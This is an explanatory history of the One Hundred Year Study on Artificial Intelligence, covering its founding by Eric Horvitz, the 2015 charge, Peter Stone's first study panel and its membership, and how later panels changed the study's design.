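# Peter Stone and the first AI100 study panel, 2015–2016: how it was set up and how it wrote its report

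## How Eric Horvitz founded the One Hundred Year Study

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that gathers a panel of experts every five years to assess artificial intelligence and its effects on people and society. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, founded it in 2014 to run for at least a century. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel. He and 16 colleagues wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), which examined eight areas of city life, from transportation to entertainment, and forecast how AI might change each by 2030. The 28,000-word report came out on 1 September 2016. In the university's announcement, Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*, Stone presented the report as a realistic basis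 for discussing a technology that people knew mostly from science fiction.

Two more panels have reported since. The second wrote *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). By then Stone chaired the committee that oversees the project, according to *AI100* (2021), an event notice from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The third panel, under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published *AI Goes Mainstream* in November 2026.

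### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

AI100 grew out of an earlier and much smaller study. In 2008 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Stone and the two chairs.

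Under its broad terms of reference, the panel was to consider what successes AI might have and when, what disruption might follow, and what researchers could do in advance to improve the outcome. It was also to respond to the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines. On this fear, the terms cited the statistician I. J. Good, who had written of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had predicted a "singularity" driven by such machines.

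*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarises the conclusions of the panel's three subgroups. David McAllester led the one on long-term concerns and control. Its members doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control was likely, and they suggested that scientists explain to the public why they felt comfortable. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", partly so that researchers could judge how likely one was. That request is in tension with the plan to reassure the public, because the panel was already confident that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, even though some members thought the term was not properly defined.

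The near-term subgroup, led by Milind Tambe, looked for places where AI research might cause friction with society, which the chairs called "rough edges". It recommended work on privacy, on cooperation between people and machines, and on systems that can explain their reasoning. It also considered threats from criminals and hostile governments, such as future malware that might learn about its victims over long periods and then secretly act against them. The chairs knew of no such attack but thought it wise to begin research on defences. David Waltz's subgroup studied ethics and law. It asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did costly and unforeseen harm, and what it would mean for people to live with machines that appeared to care about them but felt nothing.

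After several months of email and telephone discussion, members met at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. (The preface to the 2016 report describes a three-day meeting.) AAAI's list of 19 attendees does not include Stone. Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material. Horvitz and Selman welcomed the comparison but said the circumstances were different. The biologists had met under a moratorium on their own research, with an urgent problem to address, whereas AI researchers were, if anything, a little disappointed by how slowly their field was moving.

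Selman later recalled, in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, a general sentiment that AI called for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. Accounts of the panel's findings also changed. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about loss of control, but Horvitz's slides about AI100, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), listed "differences" among the panelists over the rise of superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a mostly sceptical group can contain dissenters, but the 2009 text is the better guide to what the panel thought at the time.

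### Why a century, and why a university

Horvitz (2014) gave his reasons for a permanent study in *Reflections and Framing*, which became known as the framing memo. He wrote that many of the questions the AAAI panel had raised "would not be easy to address in a single setting", and he wanted a programme that would return to them at intervals and build up an archive. Barbara Grosz, the Harvard computer scientist who became the first chair of AI100's oversight committee, gave a related reason in her slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. She argued that the process had to endure because it is hard to foresee either the opportunities AI will offer or the trouble that pursuing them will cause.

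Unlike a single panel, a recurring study can also check old forecasts against what happened. The first question in the memo's list of topics includes how well people had predicted AI's progress. The 2016 report's preface likewise expressed the hope that its failures as well as its successes in prediction would be useful to later panels. This part of the plan has worked at least once. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the notice for a talk by Wooldridge, describes the third report as revisiting the 2021 panel's predictions and examining why experts had underestimated how far AI would advance simply by using more data and computing power. Five years turned out to be a long gap between reports, however. After the first report, AI100 also started the AI Index, which tracks the field annually.

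Horvitz wrote that he "converged on" a university as the most stable and nurturing home for a long study, which suggests that he had considered other kinds of institution, though he named none. The AAAI panel had been one president's initiative during a single term, and a study meant to outlive its founder needed a more permanent home. Stanford was a leading center of AI research and had strong departments of law, medicine, philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, all of which Horvitz expected the study to need. He had earned both his doctorate and his medical degree there, and he knew its president, John Hennessy, as a fellow computer scientist. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) at first reported that the two men had thought of the project together. The newspaper then corrected this to say that Horvitz had brought the idea to Hennessy,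 who supported it.

Horvitz made his proposal early in 2014, and Stanford accepted it in June after what he called a great deal of discussion. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) dates the public launch to December. The preface to the 2016 report gives "the fall of 2014", which is less precise but does not necessarily conflict. The first press coverage fits a December launch, with Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* appearing on 6 January 2015.

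Stanford News reported that Horvitz and his wife, Mary, created the AI100 endowment in 2014, but did not state the sum. An endowment pays for a project from its investment returns, so AI100 would not have to win a new grant for each panel. Horvitz described it as lasting "for as long as Stanford exists".

### Who does what

The framing memo describes a division of labour that has largely survived. A faculty director at Stanford oversees administration and the programme as a whole. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering and computer science, took that post. A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees the individual studies. Every five years it recruits a Study Panel, and it may set terms of reference to narrow the panel's subject. The panel spends about a year assessing how AI is developing and affecting society, then delivers its findings and recommendations in a written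 report and a public presentation.

The work then returns to the Standing Committee, which takes the findings to governments, companies and anyone else who might use them, and remains available to discuss them until the next study. Stanford keeps a digital archive, and Horvitz promised the public access to "reports, deliberations, and related materials". The deliberations would show later readers how a panel had reached its conclusions.

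The panel decides what its report says, but the committee has a good deal of influence over it because it chooses the questions and who will answer them. In the first round, the committee used that influence freely by issuing a written charge in August 2015 that fixed the place, period and theme before most of the authors had joined.

The first Standing Committee had seven members:

- Barbara Grosz of Harvard University, chair
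- Russ Altman of Stanford, the faculty director
- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research
- Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia
- Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Yoav Shoham of Stanford

Four of the new committee's seven members, Grosz, Horvitz, Mackworth and Mitchell, had served on the AAAI panel. Most of the seven were computer scientists; the main exception was Mulligan, a specialist in technology law and policy. Grosz and Stone reported in 2018 that the committee had since added members from the social sciences and humanities.

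Horvitz had helped to pay for the project and had written its founding document, and he now sat on the committee that would choose the first study panel's question and chair. He also worked for a company with a large commercial interest in AI. There were some checks on his influence: someone else chaired the committee, seats rotated, and Horvitz told The Stanford Daily that his list of topics was only an initial framing and might change. But the memo contains no rule about donors on the committee and no procedure for conflicts of interest, which is a noticeable gap for a project that hoped to advise governments on AI for a hundred years.

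### Eighteen topics

Most of the framing memo is a list of 18 topics that future panels might study. Horvitz called them a sampling and did not rank them. They fall roughly into five groups.

Three topics concern progress and its uses: technical trends and surprises, the main opportunities for AI, and delays in putting AI to work. Another five deal with institutions: privacy, democracy and freedom, law, ethics, and economics. Under these, Horvitz asked, for example, whether a system that sounds human on the telephone should have to disclose that it is a machine, and what happens to free thought when software can learn to change people's votes without their noticing.

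Four more topics are about people living and working with machines: collaboration, the use of AI to make up for weaknesses in human thinking, the psychology of people's responses to smart machines, and communication with the public. On collaboration, the memo cites China Airlines flight 006 as an example of the risk when control passes between an automated system and a person. Neuroscience and the philosophy of mind are the most academic topics on the list, and the latter includes the question of whether a machine could be conscious.

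The remaining four topics are warfare, criminal uses of AI, safety and autonomy, and loss of control. On warfare, Horvitz noted that weapons had used AI methods for decades, and he asked what new kinds of autonomy military competition might produce. On crime, he took up the AAAI panel's warning about malware that learns. On safety, he asked how engineers could specify and verify the behaviour of an autonomous system, especially in situations nobody had planned for, and whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act. On loss of control, he asked whether a superintelligence that acts against human wishes is possible, how it might arise, and what research or precautions would make it less likely.

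The founding document listed these dangers but did not treat them as the main problem. Horvitz argued that proven uses of AI in healthcare, education and transportation had not left the laboratory, and that the delay was wasting money and causing deaths. He expected that such missed opportunities "will likely continue to outweigh concerns that some have voiced" about AI. He gave no figures for either side of that comparison, and the more speculative dangers would have been hard to quantify. Similarly, in the passage on loss of control, he wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and one benefit he saw in studying the subject was that researchers might show the feared outcomes to be infeasible. Another topic for study was whether public anxiety could slow or stop valuable research. The 2016 panel later took a similar position when it found no imminent threat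 to humankind.

Twelve years later, Horvitz's list of topics has held up better than the weight he gave them. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the third panel's main findings that cybersecurity has become a major area of risk and that dangers once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging. The panel also found that military AI had gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation" to a transformative force in active conflicts. That description is odd, because Horvitz had already called military AI decades old in 2014. These findings don't show that he was wrong about the harm of delay, which may well have been enormous. Warfare was among the topics he suggested from the beginning, and the first Standing Committee set it aside when it settled on a question that excluded it.

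## Setting the question: a North American city in 2030

According to AI100's 2016 report, the Standing Committee asked the Study Panel to consider a typical North American city by 2030, and the panel then picked the eight domains it considered most salient. Decisions by both groups therefore explain why the report covers entertainment but not warfare.

*Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel* (Grosz, Altman and colleagues, 2015) listed ten aspects of life that AI would probably affect by 2030. The panel made four of them (work, transportation, healthcare and public safety) into domains with almost the same names. It gave no domain to others, such as the environment and people's perception of themselves, so it evidently felt free to choose.

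### Months instead of years

When AI100 launched in December 2014, its organisers expected to have several years to prepare the first study. Grosz and Stone recalled that the organisers planned to use the time to bring in scholars from the social sciences and humanities, find a topic and recruit a panel. They dropped this plan within a few months because AI was entering daily life and attracting public scrutiny too quickly. The committee first met in 2015, according to Nanowerk's (2016) reprint of Stanford's announcement of the report. It had written the charge by August. The panel started work in mid-autumn that year, and its report came out 21 months after the launch.

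The committee saved time almost entirely by shortening the preparation. The panel still had roughly ten months, not much less than the year or so that Horvitz's framing memo had allowed. But the committee, made up mostly of computer scientists, had to settle the question before it could consult other disciplines as widely as it had planned. The hurry is easy to defend, because the project wanted to inform a public debate already under way. Lack of time also directly affected the question, as one of the committee's two reasons for looking only at North America.

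### What the charge asked for

All seven members of the committee signed the charge as its authors. By Grosz and Stone's account, it asked the panel to do four things:

- identify possible advances in AI over the next 15 years and their potential effects on daily life in cities, with a focus on North America
- specify the scientific, engineering, policy and legal work that those advances would need
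- consider what people could do to steer the results towards the good of society
- deliberate on the problems of design, ethics and policy that the advances would raise

The committee also required the panel to discuss AI in a context that showed how its subfields depend on one another and how the technologies interact with many kinds of human activity.

The committee asked for much more than a forecast, but it asked only about "possible" advances and "potential" influences. In the executive summary of the 2016 report, the panel described its task as considering the "likely" influences of AI. The difference matters for grading the report, because an advance that never arrives may count as a failed prediction only if the panel called it likely.

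The charge also leans towards building. The panel was to work out what the advances would require and to shape their consequences, but it was not directly asked whether some of them were worth having at all. A panel could still raise that question under ethics. The emphasis on building fits Horvitz's concern about the harm from delay.

Grosz and colleagues expected two kinds of surprise. AI might acquire an ability that nobody had foreseen, or an advance that everybody had foreseen might disrupt society in an unexpected way. Because no panel can list such surprises ahead of time, the committee had the panel think early about how people design AI systems and what policies should govern them.

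### The alternatives

The committee considered at least four ways of framing the study: a survey of AI's subfields, a close examination of one technology, a study of one area of application, and a broad theme. Grosz and Stone explained why the committee chose a theme but did not record its objections to the other options. The main considerations can still be reconstructed.

The committee wanted the report to reach the general public, industry and governments as well as AI researchers. A survey of AI's subfields would have been mainly a report by researchers for researchers. It would also have been the safest report to write, because researchers can describe their own specialities with some authority and each later panel could have updated it chapter by chapter. The panel still included a short survey, in a section on research trends that runs from machine learning to neuromorphic computing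 (hardware modelled loosely on the brain).

Studying one technology would have allowed more depth, and later events somewhat support this option. One of the two examples the committee discussed was natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, which led to the general-purpose chatbots of the 2020s. People use these chatbots in all areas of life, so they don't fit naturally into a study divided by area. In 2016 the panel wrote that no existing approach amounted to a "general purpose" AI. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported that Wooldridge said ten years later that such tools had become an everyday reality for millions of people since 2021.

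Still, a 2016 report on language processing might well have missed this too. The 2021 panel, with five more years of evidence, also underestimated how far the technology would advance. And a report on a single technique would have had less room for schools, policing or jobs, which were much of the reason AI100 existed.

The first panel covered eight domains in one report. Covering one domain per report, with a report every five years, would have taken AI100 40 years. A report on healthcare or transportation alone would, however, have had an obvious readership, and the committee could have recruited specialists to write it.

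In the preface to the 2016 report, the committee justified using a theme by arguing that AI's uses and effects "will not occur independently of one another", or of other changes in society and technology. Grosz and Stone gave a slightly different reason, that the committee wanted a context that would bring out both the social setting and a broad range of technical developments. A self-driving car, for example, also affects jobs, roads and where people choose to live. The argument is sound, but a theme also spreads a panel's effort thinly and can exclude a subject for reasons unrelated to its importance.

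### From daily life to one kind of city

The committee called its theme "AI and Life in 2030" and then narrowed it twice, to cities and to the cities of one continent.

Neither the preface nor Grosz and Stone's article explains why the committee looked 15 years ahead rather than 10 or 25. Fifteen years is long enough for cities to change noticeably and short enough for decisions made in 2016 to matter. It also let two later panels check the forecasts partway, and the panel due to report in 2031 will be able to judge them in full.

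The panel reviewed the previous 15 years in each domain before projecting the next 15. Looking back gives a sense of how much can change in that time, but it is a poor guide if the pace changes, as it seems to have done. Smith lists among the third panel's main findings that AI had developed at an unprecedented pace over the past five years and that few people had predicted where this would lead.

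The committee gave two reasons for focusing on cities: they have been central to most of human history, and many AI technologies are likely to come together there in the lives of individuals and communities. Only the second reason has much to do with AI, since the first would justify a study of cities on almost any subject. The preface adds that most people live in large urban areas, which makes the choice look more inclusive than it was, because the committee then excluded most of the world's cities.

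The committee limited the study to North America because urban settings and cultures vary greatly around the world, and the panel did not have time to do them justice. These are good reasons for studying one region, but they don't explain why the committee chose North America, and it gave no reason for that choice. The most likely explanation is that all seven of its members worked there. Cities also vary within the continent. Mexico City, Houston and Montreal differ in language, income and density, and it is not obvious which of them is the report's "typical North American city."

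The panel defended the focus as a way to highlight specific changes in the everyday lives of the millions of people who live in such cities. That is probably the best argument for it, because choosing a particular setting helped the panel make specific forecasts, such as that city-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work.

### What the frame left out

The design was meant to make the panel consider technologies together, and it partly worked. The panel noticed that self-driving cars and household robots both depend on safe and reliable hardware, and that AI in policing and AI in poor communities face a similar problem of public trust. It also traced the effects of driverless vehicles on traffic, parking and the layout of the city. But it wrote up its eight domains in separate chapters, so readers have to work out for themselves how a resident in 2030 would encounter all of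 these systems in a single day.

The most serious omission was military AI. The committee wrote in the preface that it left the subject out because the study focused on life in North American cities. It added that it did not mean to minimise the need to monitor AI in defence and warfare, including potentially destabilising developments. Two years later, Grosz and Stone repeated that the committee considered the subject important and expected future panels to take it up.

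This reply is reasonable, but it treats the exclusion as a by-product when the committee could have avoided it by adding a separate question on a subject that did not fit the theme, as it did for other subjects in 2021. Grosz and Stone also attributed the exclusion to the focus on "urban life", which is less convincing than the explanation in the preface because cities are often battlefields. A study of cities worldwide would have had difficulty leaving war out, so the restriction to North America explains much of the exclusion.

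The committee expected the panel's projections and guidance to have "broader global relevance", and it planned to make later studies more international in scope and participation. That expectation is somewhat at odds with the reason for the restriction. If cities differ so much that a panel cannot cover them together, conclusions about one kind of city should not apply very well to others. Some might, since a robot's sensors face much the same limits in Lagos as in Chicago. But the forecast about car ownership assumes a city where most households have cars to give up, and advice on law and regulation depends on the country even more.

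The panel did not examine the countryside. In the executive summary, it named agriculture as an industry where AI and robots would spread, but farming lies outside a city and did not become one of the report's domains.

### The standing questions

The committee dropped the single setting after one report. Its charge for the second study, "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions", kept the interest in daily life and extended it to people and societies worldwide. The panel received 12 standing questions instead of a city and a date, plus two questions from preparatory workshops in 2019. One of these two was about using AI to predict human behaviour, and the other was about AI in caring for people.

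The preface to AI100's 2021 report traces the standing questions to a remark by Horvitz that it takes at least two points to define a line. If the study changed its subject every five years, its reports would not show a trend. Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives two of the questions: what the most important advances in AI are, and what the most inspiring open challenges are. Others concern AI's dangers, its effects on society and how the public sees it. Stone called the questions a template for future panels to answer every five years. The 2016 report had not used them, so the committee also asked the 2021 panel to annotate that report and indicate what had changed.

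The new design moved some power from the panel to the committee. In 2015 the committee had fixed the place and date and let the panel divide up the subject. Now it wrote all 14 questions before assembling the panel. In the 2021 preface it described the standing questions as suggestions that future panels could "potentially" reuse. By 2026 reusing them had become the rule, and Stanford HAI, in its notice for a talk by Wooldridge, describes returning to the same questions every five years as part of how the project works.

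For the third report, Wooldridge's 12-member panel answered the 12 standing questions and added two deep dives. The deep dives presumably make room for subjects that can't be anticipated in a fixed list, as the workshop questions did in the second report.

The answers about danger show the benefit of fixed questions. In 2021, Stanford HAI reported at the time, the panel did not envision superintelligent machines taking over the world. It worried more about deliberate misuse, such as faked videos, and about people accepting biased systems as neutral. The 2026 panel saw science-fiction risks beginning to emerge. The two panels had different members and sizes, so a changed answer may partly reflect who was asked. Even so, two answers to one question are much easier to compare than a forecast about city life and a general review of AI.

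AI100 lost this concrete setting when it moved to standing questions. The 2016 panel predicted that traffic jams and parking problems in a North American city would become obsolete, and by 2030 residents will be able to judge whether it was right. A list of the most important advances is harder to prove wrong. The city also gave the panel a reason to ask how one technology would affect another, which is easier to overlook when answering separate questions. AI100 could have combined the two approaches, keeping standing questions for comparison and examining one place or group of people closely each time. A future committee could use the deep dives for that closer examination.

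Fixed questions can't solve the problem of speed that forced the committee to hurry in 2015. According to Constantin, the third panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

The later studies kept both of the committee's promises. The 2021 report was worldwide in scope. The third report covers international governance, and Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, notes that three of its authors work in Germany.

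Military AI came back more gradually. In 2021 it was a case study within the standing question on governance. There AI100 reported that, as of 2020, 13 countries had discussed legislation on autonomous lethal weapons and only Belgium had passed any. The committee still described opinions as evolving. By November 2026 the role of military AI in active conflicts was one of the third panel's 12 main findings. The first panel did not assess military uses, so AI100 can compare that finding with its own work only as far back as the 2021 case study.

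## Recruiting Peter Stone and the other sixteen members

The Standing Committee wrote the study panel's charge in the summer of 2015 and recruited Peter Stone as chair. The panel began work in mid-autumn, so Stone and the committee had only a few months to find the other 16 members. Some readers later thought they had not looked widely enough.

### The chair

Stone works on robots and on software agents that learn. He earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in 1998 and then worked in an AI research department at AT&T Labs until 2002, according to *Peter Stone*, a profile from GESDA, a Geneva foundation concerned with emerging science. His research on autonomous vehicles and traffic control at the University of Texas at Austin dates to 2003, according to The Daily Texan, the university's student newspaper. By the time of ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters Interview with Peter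 Stone* (2017), he held an endowed chair, helped run the computer science department and headed the university's robotics programme. He had also co-founded a company, Cogitai.

The committee never stated on record why it chose Stone. In the 2016 preface it thanked him for agreeing to serve, and Grosz and Stone wrote only that the committee recruited him. He had obvious qualifications. He had served on the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 with four of the committee's seven members, so they knew him from a similar study. His research crossed several subfields, which suited a charge that included examining how those subfields depend on one another. He also worked for neither Stanford, the host, nor Microsoft, the founder's employer. Any of these might have counted, or the committee may have needed someone who could start at once.

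Stone and the committee chose the other members together. He then led the panel's discussions and the writing of the report. Barbara Grosz, the committee's chair, seems to have handled most of the dealings between the committee and the panel, which thanked her for "mediating between two large, very passionate committees". The panel did not explain what the two groups had disagreed about.

Stone spoke for the report when it came out, including in UT Austin's release-day interview, *Q&A with Peter Stone*. In Marc Airhart's announcement, he warned of profound challenges to jobs and incomes that people should begin to address immediately. He told The Daily Texan that the biggest misconception was that a single artificial intelligence could be "sprinkled on any application to make it smarter". That was a fair warning in 2016, though general-purpose chatbots have since weakened it.

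Stone also told the newspaper that autonomous cars would be many people's first experience with AI. The panel had claimed more narrowly that such cars would be most people's first experience with *physically embodied* AI. Its claim is easier to defend, since chatbots reached far more people before driverless cars did.

### The seventeen members

AI100 printed each member's affiliation in the 2016 report but not their field. The last column below gives the work each member was mainly known for.

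| Member | Affiliation in 2016 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Stone (chair) | University of Texas at Austin | Robotics, machine learning |
| Rodney Brooks | Rethink Robotics | Robotics |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Economics of information technology |
| Ryan Calo | University of Washington | Law |
| Oren Etzioni | Allen Institute for AI | Natural language processing, web search |
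| Greg Hager | Johns Hopkins University | Computer vision, medical robotics |
| Julia Hirschberg | Columbia University | Speech and language processing |
| Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan | Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, India | Machine learning |
| Ece Kamar | Microsoft Research | Collaboration between people and AI |
| Sarit Kraus | Bar-Ilan University, Israel | Multi-agent systems, automated negotiation |
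| Kevin Leyton-Brown | University of British Columbia, Canada | Game theory in AI |
| David Parkes | Harvard University | Game theory in AI, market design |
| William Press | University of Texas at Austin | Computational biology, statistics |
| AnnaLee Saxenian | University of California, Berkeley | Political science, regional economies |
| Julie Shah | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Collaboration between people and robots |
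| Milind Tambe | University of Southern California | Multi-agent systems, security |
| Astro Teller | X, Alphabet's laboratory for experimental technology | Machine learning, new technology |

Thirteen members worked at universities. Brooks, Kamar and Teller worked at companies, and Etzioni ran a non-profit institute. Fourteen of the 17 were in the United States, with one each in Canada, Israel and India.

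The panel also had 13 AI researchers, counting robotics as part of AI, though they were not the same 13 people. The other four members were Calo, Brynjolfsson, Saxenian and Press. Brynjolfsson is one of the most cited authors on the economics of information, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). Press, a physicist by training, was one of President Obama's science advisers, which may be why the preface lists "policy" among the panel's specialities. Teller is a borderline case because he had trained in AI but managed a laboratory. Counting him as an outsider would make the split 12 to five.

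### How diverse was it?

In the 2016 preface, the committee described the members as representing "diverse specialties and geographic regions, genders, and career stages". The claim about specialties is largely true within AI, where the panel covered language, vision, robotics, machine learning and game theory. Outside AI, the panel had roughly one person per discipline, and no sociologist, philosopher or psychologist. It also had no one from medicine, schoolteaching or policing, although the report discusses all three.

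Those gaps mattered because each panelist had to assess the years from 2000 to 2030 in an area they already knew, as one member recalled in an October 2016 article for the Computing Research Association that also praised the group's "impressive breadth." Stone and the committee's choice of members therefore largely determined which subjects would be covered by an expert.

Five of the 17 members were women. Career stage is harder to check because the list doesn't include ranks or ages. At least one member, Brooks, was a veteran. Stanford HAI's *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021) lists him as an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT.

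The claim is weakest on geography. UT Austin and The Daily Texan went even further, describing experts "from around the world". A mostly North American panel is defensible for a study of North American cities, though it is more surprising that nobody on it worked in Mexico.

### The reply and the remedies

Two years later Grosz and Stone conceded that the panel had been "less geographically and field diverse than ideal", as some unnamed readers had pointed out. They wrote that diversity had been the goal but that the shortened schedule had hindered it. They did not make the same concession about gender or career stage.

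The explanation is partly plausible, since people in a hurry tend to ask people they know. Of the 16 members who joined Stone, four shared an employer with someone on the committee: Kamar with Horvitz, Parkes with Grosz, Leyton-Brown with Alan Mackworth, and Saxenian with Deirdre Mulligan. Another, Press, worked at Stone's university. These connections do not prove that anyone was recruited through friendship, because large institutions employ many experts. But haste does not easily explain the shortage of members from other disciplines. Inviting a sociologist takes no longer than inviting a roboticist if someone on the committee knows which sociologist to invite, and this committee consisted mostly of computer scientists.

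AI100 began its fixes with the committee, which had grown from seven members to 13 by 2021. The 13 included the anthropologist Mary Gray, the sociologist Judy Wajcman and the philosopher Patrick Lin. Only Grosz and Russ Altman remained from the original group. Horvitz had left in 2019, which eased the earlier concern about having a donor on the committee. AI100 now lists computer science, sociology, ethics and economics among the committee's fields.

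The enlarged committee then invited proposals from around the world for study-workshops, which AI100 called a response to feedback on the first report. It received more than 100 proposals and funded two workshops, both held in 2019. "Prediction in Practice" examined forecasts of human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, in settings where the data don't capture the social side of people's decisions. "Coding Caring" examined the use of AI in looking after people, and how gender and working relationships affect that care.

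The open call was probably the most useful change, because it let people the committee did not know propose subjects it had not considered. It also helped with recruitment, since two of the workshops' organisers, Morgan Currie and Karen Levy, joined the 2021 panel. Three other organisers, Thomas Arnold, Johannes Himmelreich and David Robinson, discussed the project with Altman in a conference session that Stone and Gray moderated. The session was listed as IJCAI's *AI Futures*, and AIhub (2021) reported on it.

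Michael Littman of Brown University led the second panel, which also had 17 members. Only Julie Shah had served on the first. UT Austin's *AI becomes ubiquitous there are risks says new AI100 report* mentions experts in public policy, psychology and sociology as well as computer science. Counted the same way as before, eight of the 17 were AI researchers, down from 13, and nine were women, up from five.

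Geographic diversity improved less. Five members of the second panel had posts outside the United States, up from three in 2016, but those posts were in Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia, whereas the first panel had included someone working in India. Four of Littman's 16 colleagues shared an employer with him or with a committee member, compared with five of Stone's 16. The committee had more time in the second round, so the first round's short schedule was probably not the main reason for that pattern.

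The second panel expressed more concern about AI in its report. Littman told The Brown Daily Herald that the report reflected a shift in public conversation from excitement about AI to concern about its fair and ethical use (*AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, 2021). Because the public mood and the panel's membership had both changed, it is hard to know how much the wider range of disciplines contributed to the difference. Etzioni, who had no part in the update, praised the work of experts "both inside and outside of the field" in an email to GeekWire, though he thought they might have understated AI's economic impact.

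Germany supplied three members of the smaller 2026 panel, as many as all countries outside the United States had supplied in 2016. Winter names them as Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan. Constantin lists Toby Walsh as another member, and he had also served in 2021.

### Reception, and Stone's later role

The first report received wide press coverage. Grosz and Stone listed the New York Times, the Christian Science Monitor, NPR, the BBC and CBC radio. They also mentioned that AI classes used the report and that people asked to translate it into several languages. Translators needed permission because AI100 had released the report under a licence that allows copying but not adapted versions.

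Their largest claim was that the report "helped shape" a series of workshops sponsored by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the government reports that followed. The workshops ran from May to July 2016 and the panel's report did not come out until September, so any influence on them must have come through drafts or the panel's members. The published report could have affected the White House's own report on the future of AI, but that appeared only six weeks later, on 12 October. Terah Lyons, who co-wrote the announcement of the White House report, joined the 2021 panel.

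In February 2017 Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak when he announced a national AI strategy. This is better evidence that a government had noticed the report, though it doesn't show whether the report changed the strategy. Nearly all the evidence of influence comes from people involved in AI100. The panel member who wrote for the Computing Research Association was more cautious and called the study "an uncontrolled experiment", because nobody can know what researchers would have done without it.

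Stone later chaired the Standing Committee, and by 2021 he was also executive director of Sony AI America. The second panel thanked him for finding "clever solutions" to differences of opinion, much as the first had thanked Grosz. UT Austin later said he had chaired the committee "until recently". According to Stanford HAI, the chair is now Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, who served on the committee under Stone.

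Stone's move from panel to committee gave the project continuity, but it also put him in the awkward position of leading the body that advised the reviewers of his own report. The 2021 panel, which had to annotate the 2016 report, thanked the committee for comments on everything from tone to word choice. No one has suggested that Stone softened the panel's verdict, but a reviewer with no tie to him would have been more convincing.

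## Choosing eight domains and drafting the report

The panel began in the autumn of 2015 with a charge and a deadline but no earlier AI100 report to use as a model. Its 17 members worked in four countries and did most of the job remotely. Grosz and Stone describe only two in-person meetings.

### From brainstorming to release

The panel members started by refining their list of topics in a series of online brainstorming sessions. In February 2016 they met at AAAI's annual conference and spent a full day drafting sections of the report. The venue probably saved some of them a trip, since 13 of the 17 were AI researchers, many of whom would have gone to the conference anyway.

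They then revised the drafts repeatedly to make them readable for the general public. The published text shows that this work continued into the summer of 2016. It mentions that AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat a champion Go player in March, and it cites newspaper articles from June and July. Nearly all the web references give 1 August as the access date, but one is to a Wikipedia article "last modified" on 4 August, so somebody was evidently still working on the notes in the final month.

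The panel held its second meeting in July 2016, at IJCAI. (Grosz and Stone give the year as 2017, which must be a slip, because by July 2017 the report had been out for ten months.) There the panel chose its main messages, which appear as callouts in the report's margins. Choosing them last meant they could follow from the chapters, but some lost precision. In the overview, the panel wrote that inappropriate regulation would be a tragic mistake, and that poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation would be counterproductive. But in the callout on the same page, it called the poorly informed regulation a tragic mistake. Grosz and Stone later chose this callout as one of ten to reprint.

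The Standing Committee also contributed to the report, so 24 people in two groups could comment on it. Barbara Grosz's position as mediator was delicate because the committee had commissioned the study and wrote the preface, while the panel was supposed to reach its own conclusions. Kerry Tremain, who belonged to neither group, edited the text. The panel called the editing extensive and had no doubt that it had improved the report.

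Shortly before publication, Grosz, Stone and Altman (2016) sent colleagues a letter with a link to the executive summary and overview. The full text would go online at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 31 August, already 1 September in most of the world, and they asked recipients not to discuss the report publicly before then.

### The test for a domain

Grosz and Stone wrote that the panel looked for domains, or economic sectors, in which AI seemed most likely to affect city life over the next 15 years. In the report, the panel said it had chosen the areas where AI was having, or would have, the greatest impact. These tests differ, because AI might be almost certain to change entertainment a little but much less certain to change medicine a great deal. The panel did not publish scores or a list of the candidates it rejected, so readers cannot tell how it weighed the likelihood of an effect against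 its size.

The panel acknowledged that the eight domains also differ in kind. Transportation and healthcare are business sectors, home robots and entertainment are aimed more at consumers, and employment and low-resource communities (the report's term for poor communities) cut across sectors. Some topics therefore fall under more than one domain. For example, taxi drivers losing work to driverless cars is an issue for both transportation and employment.

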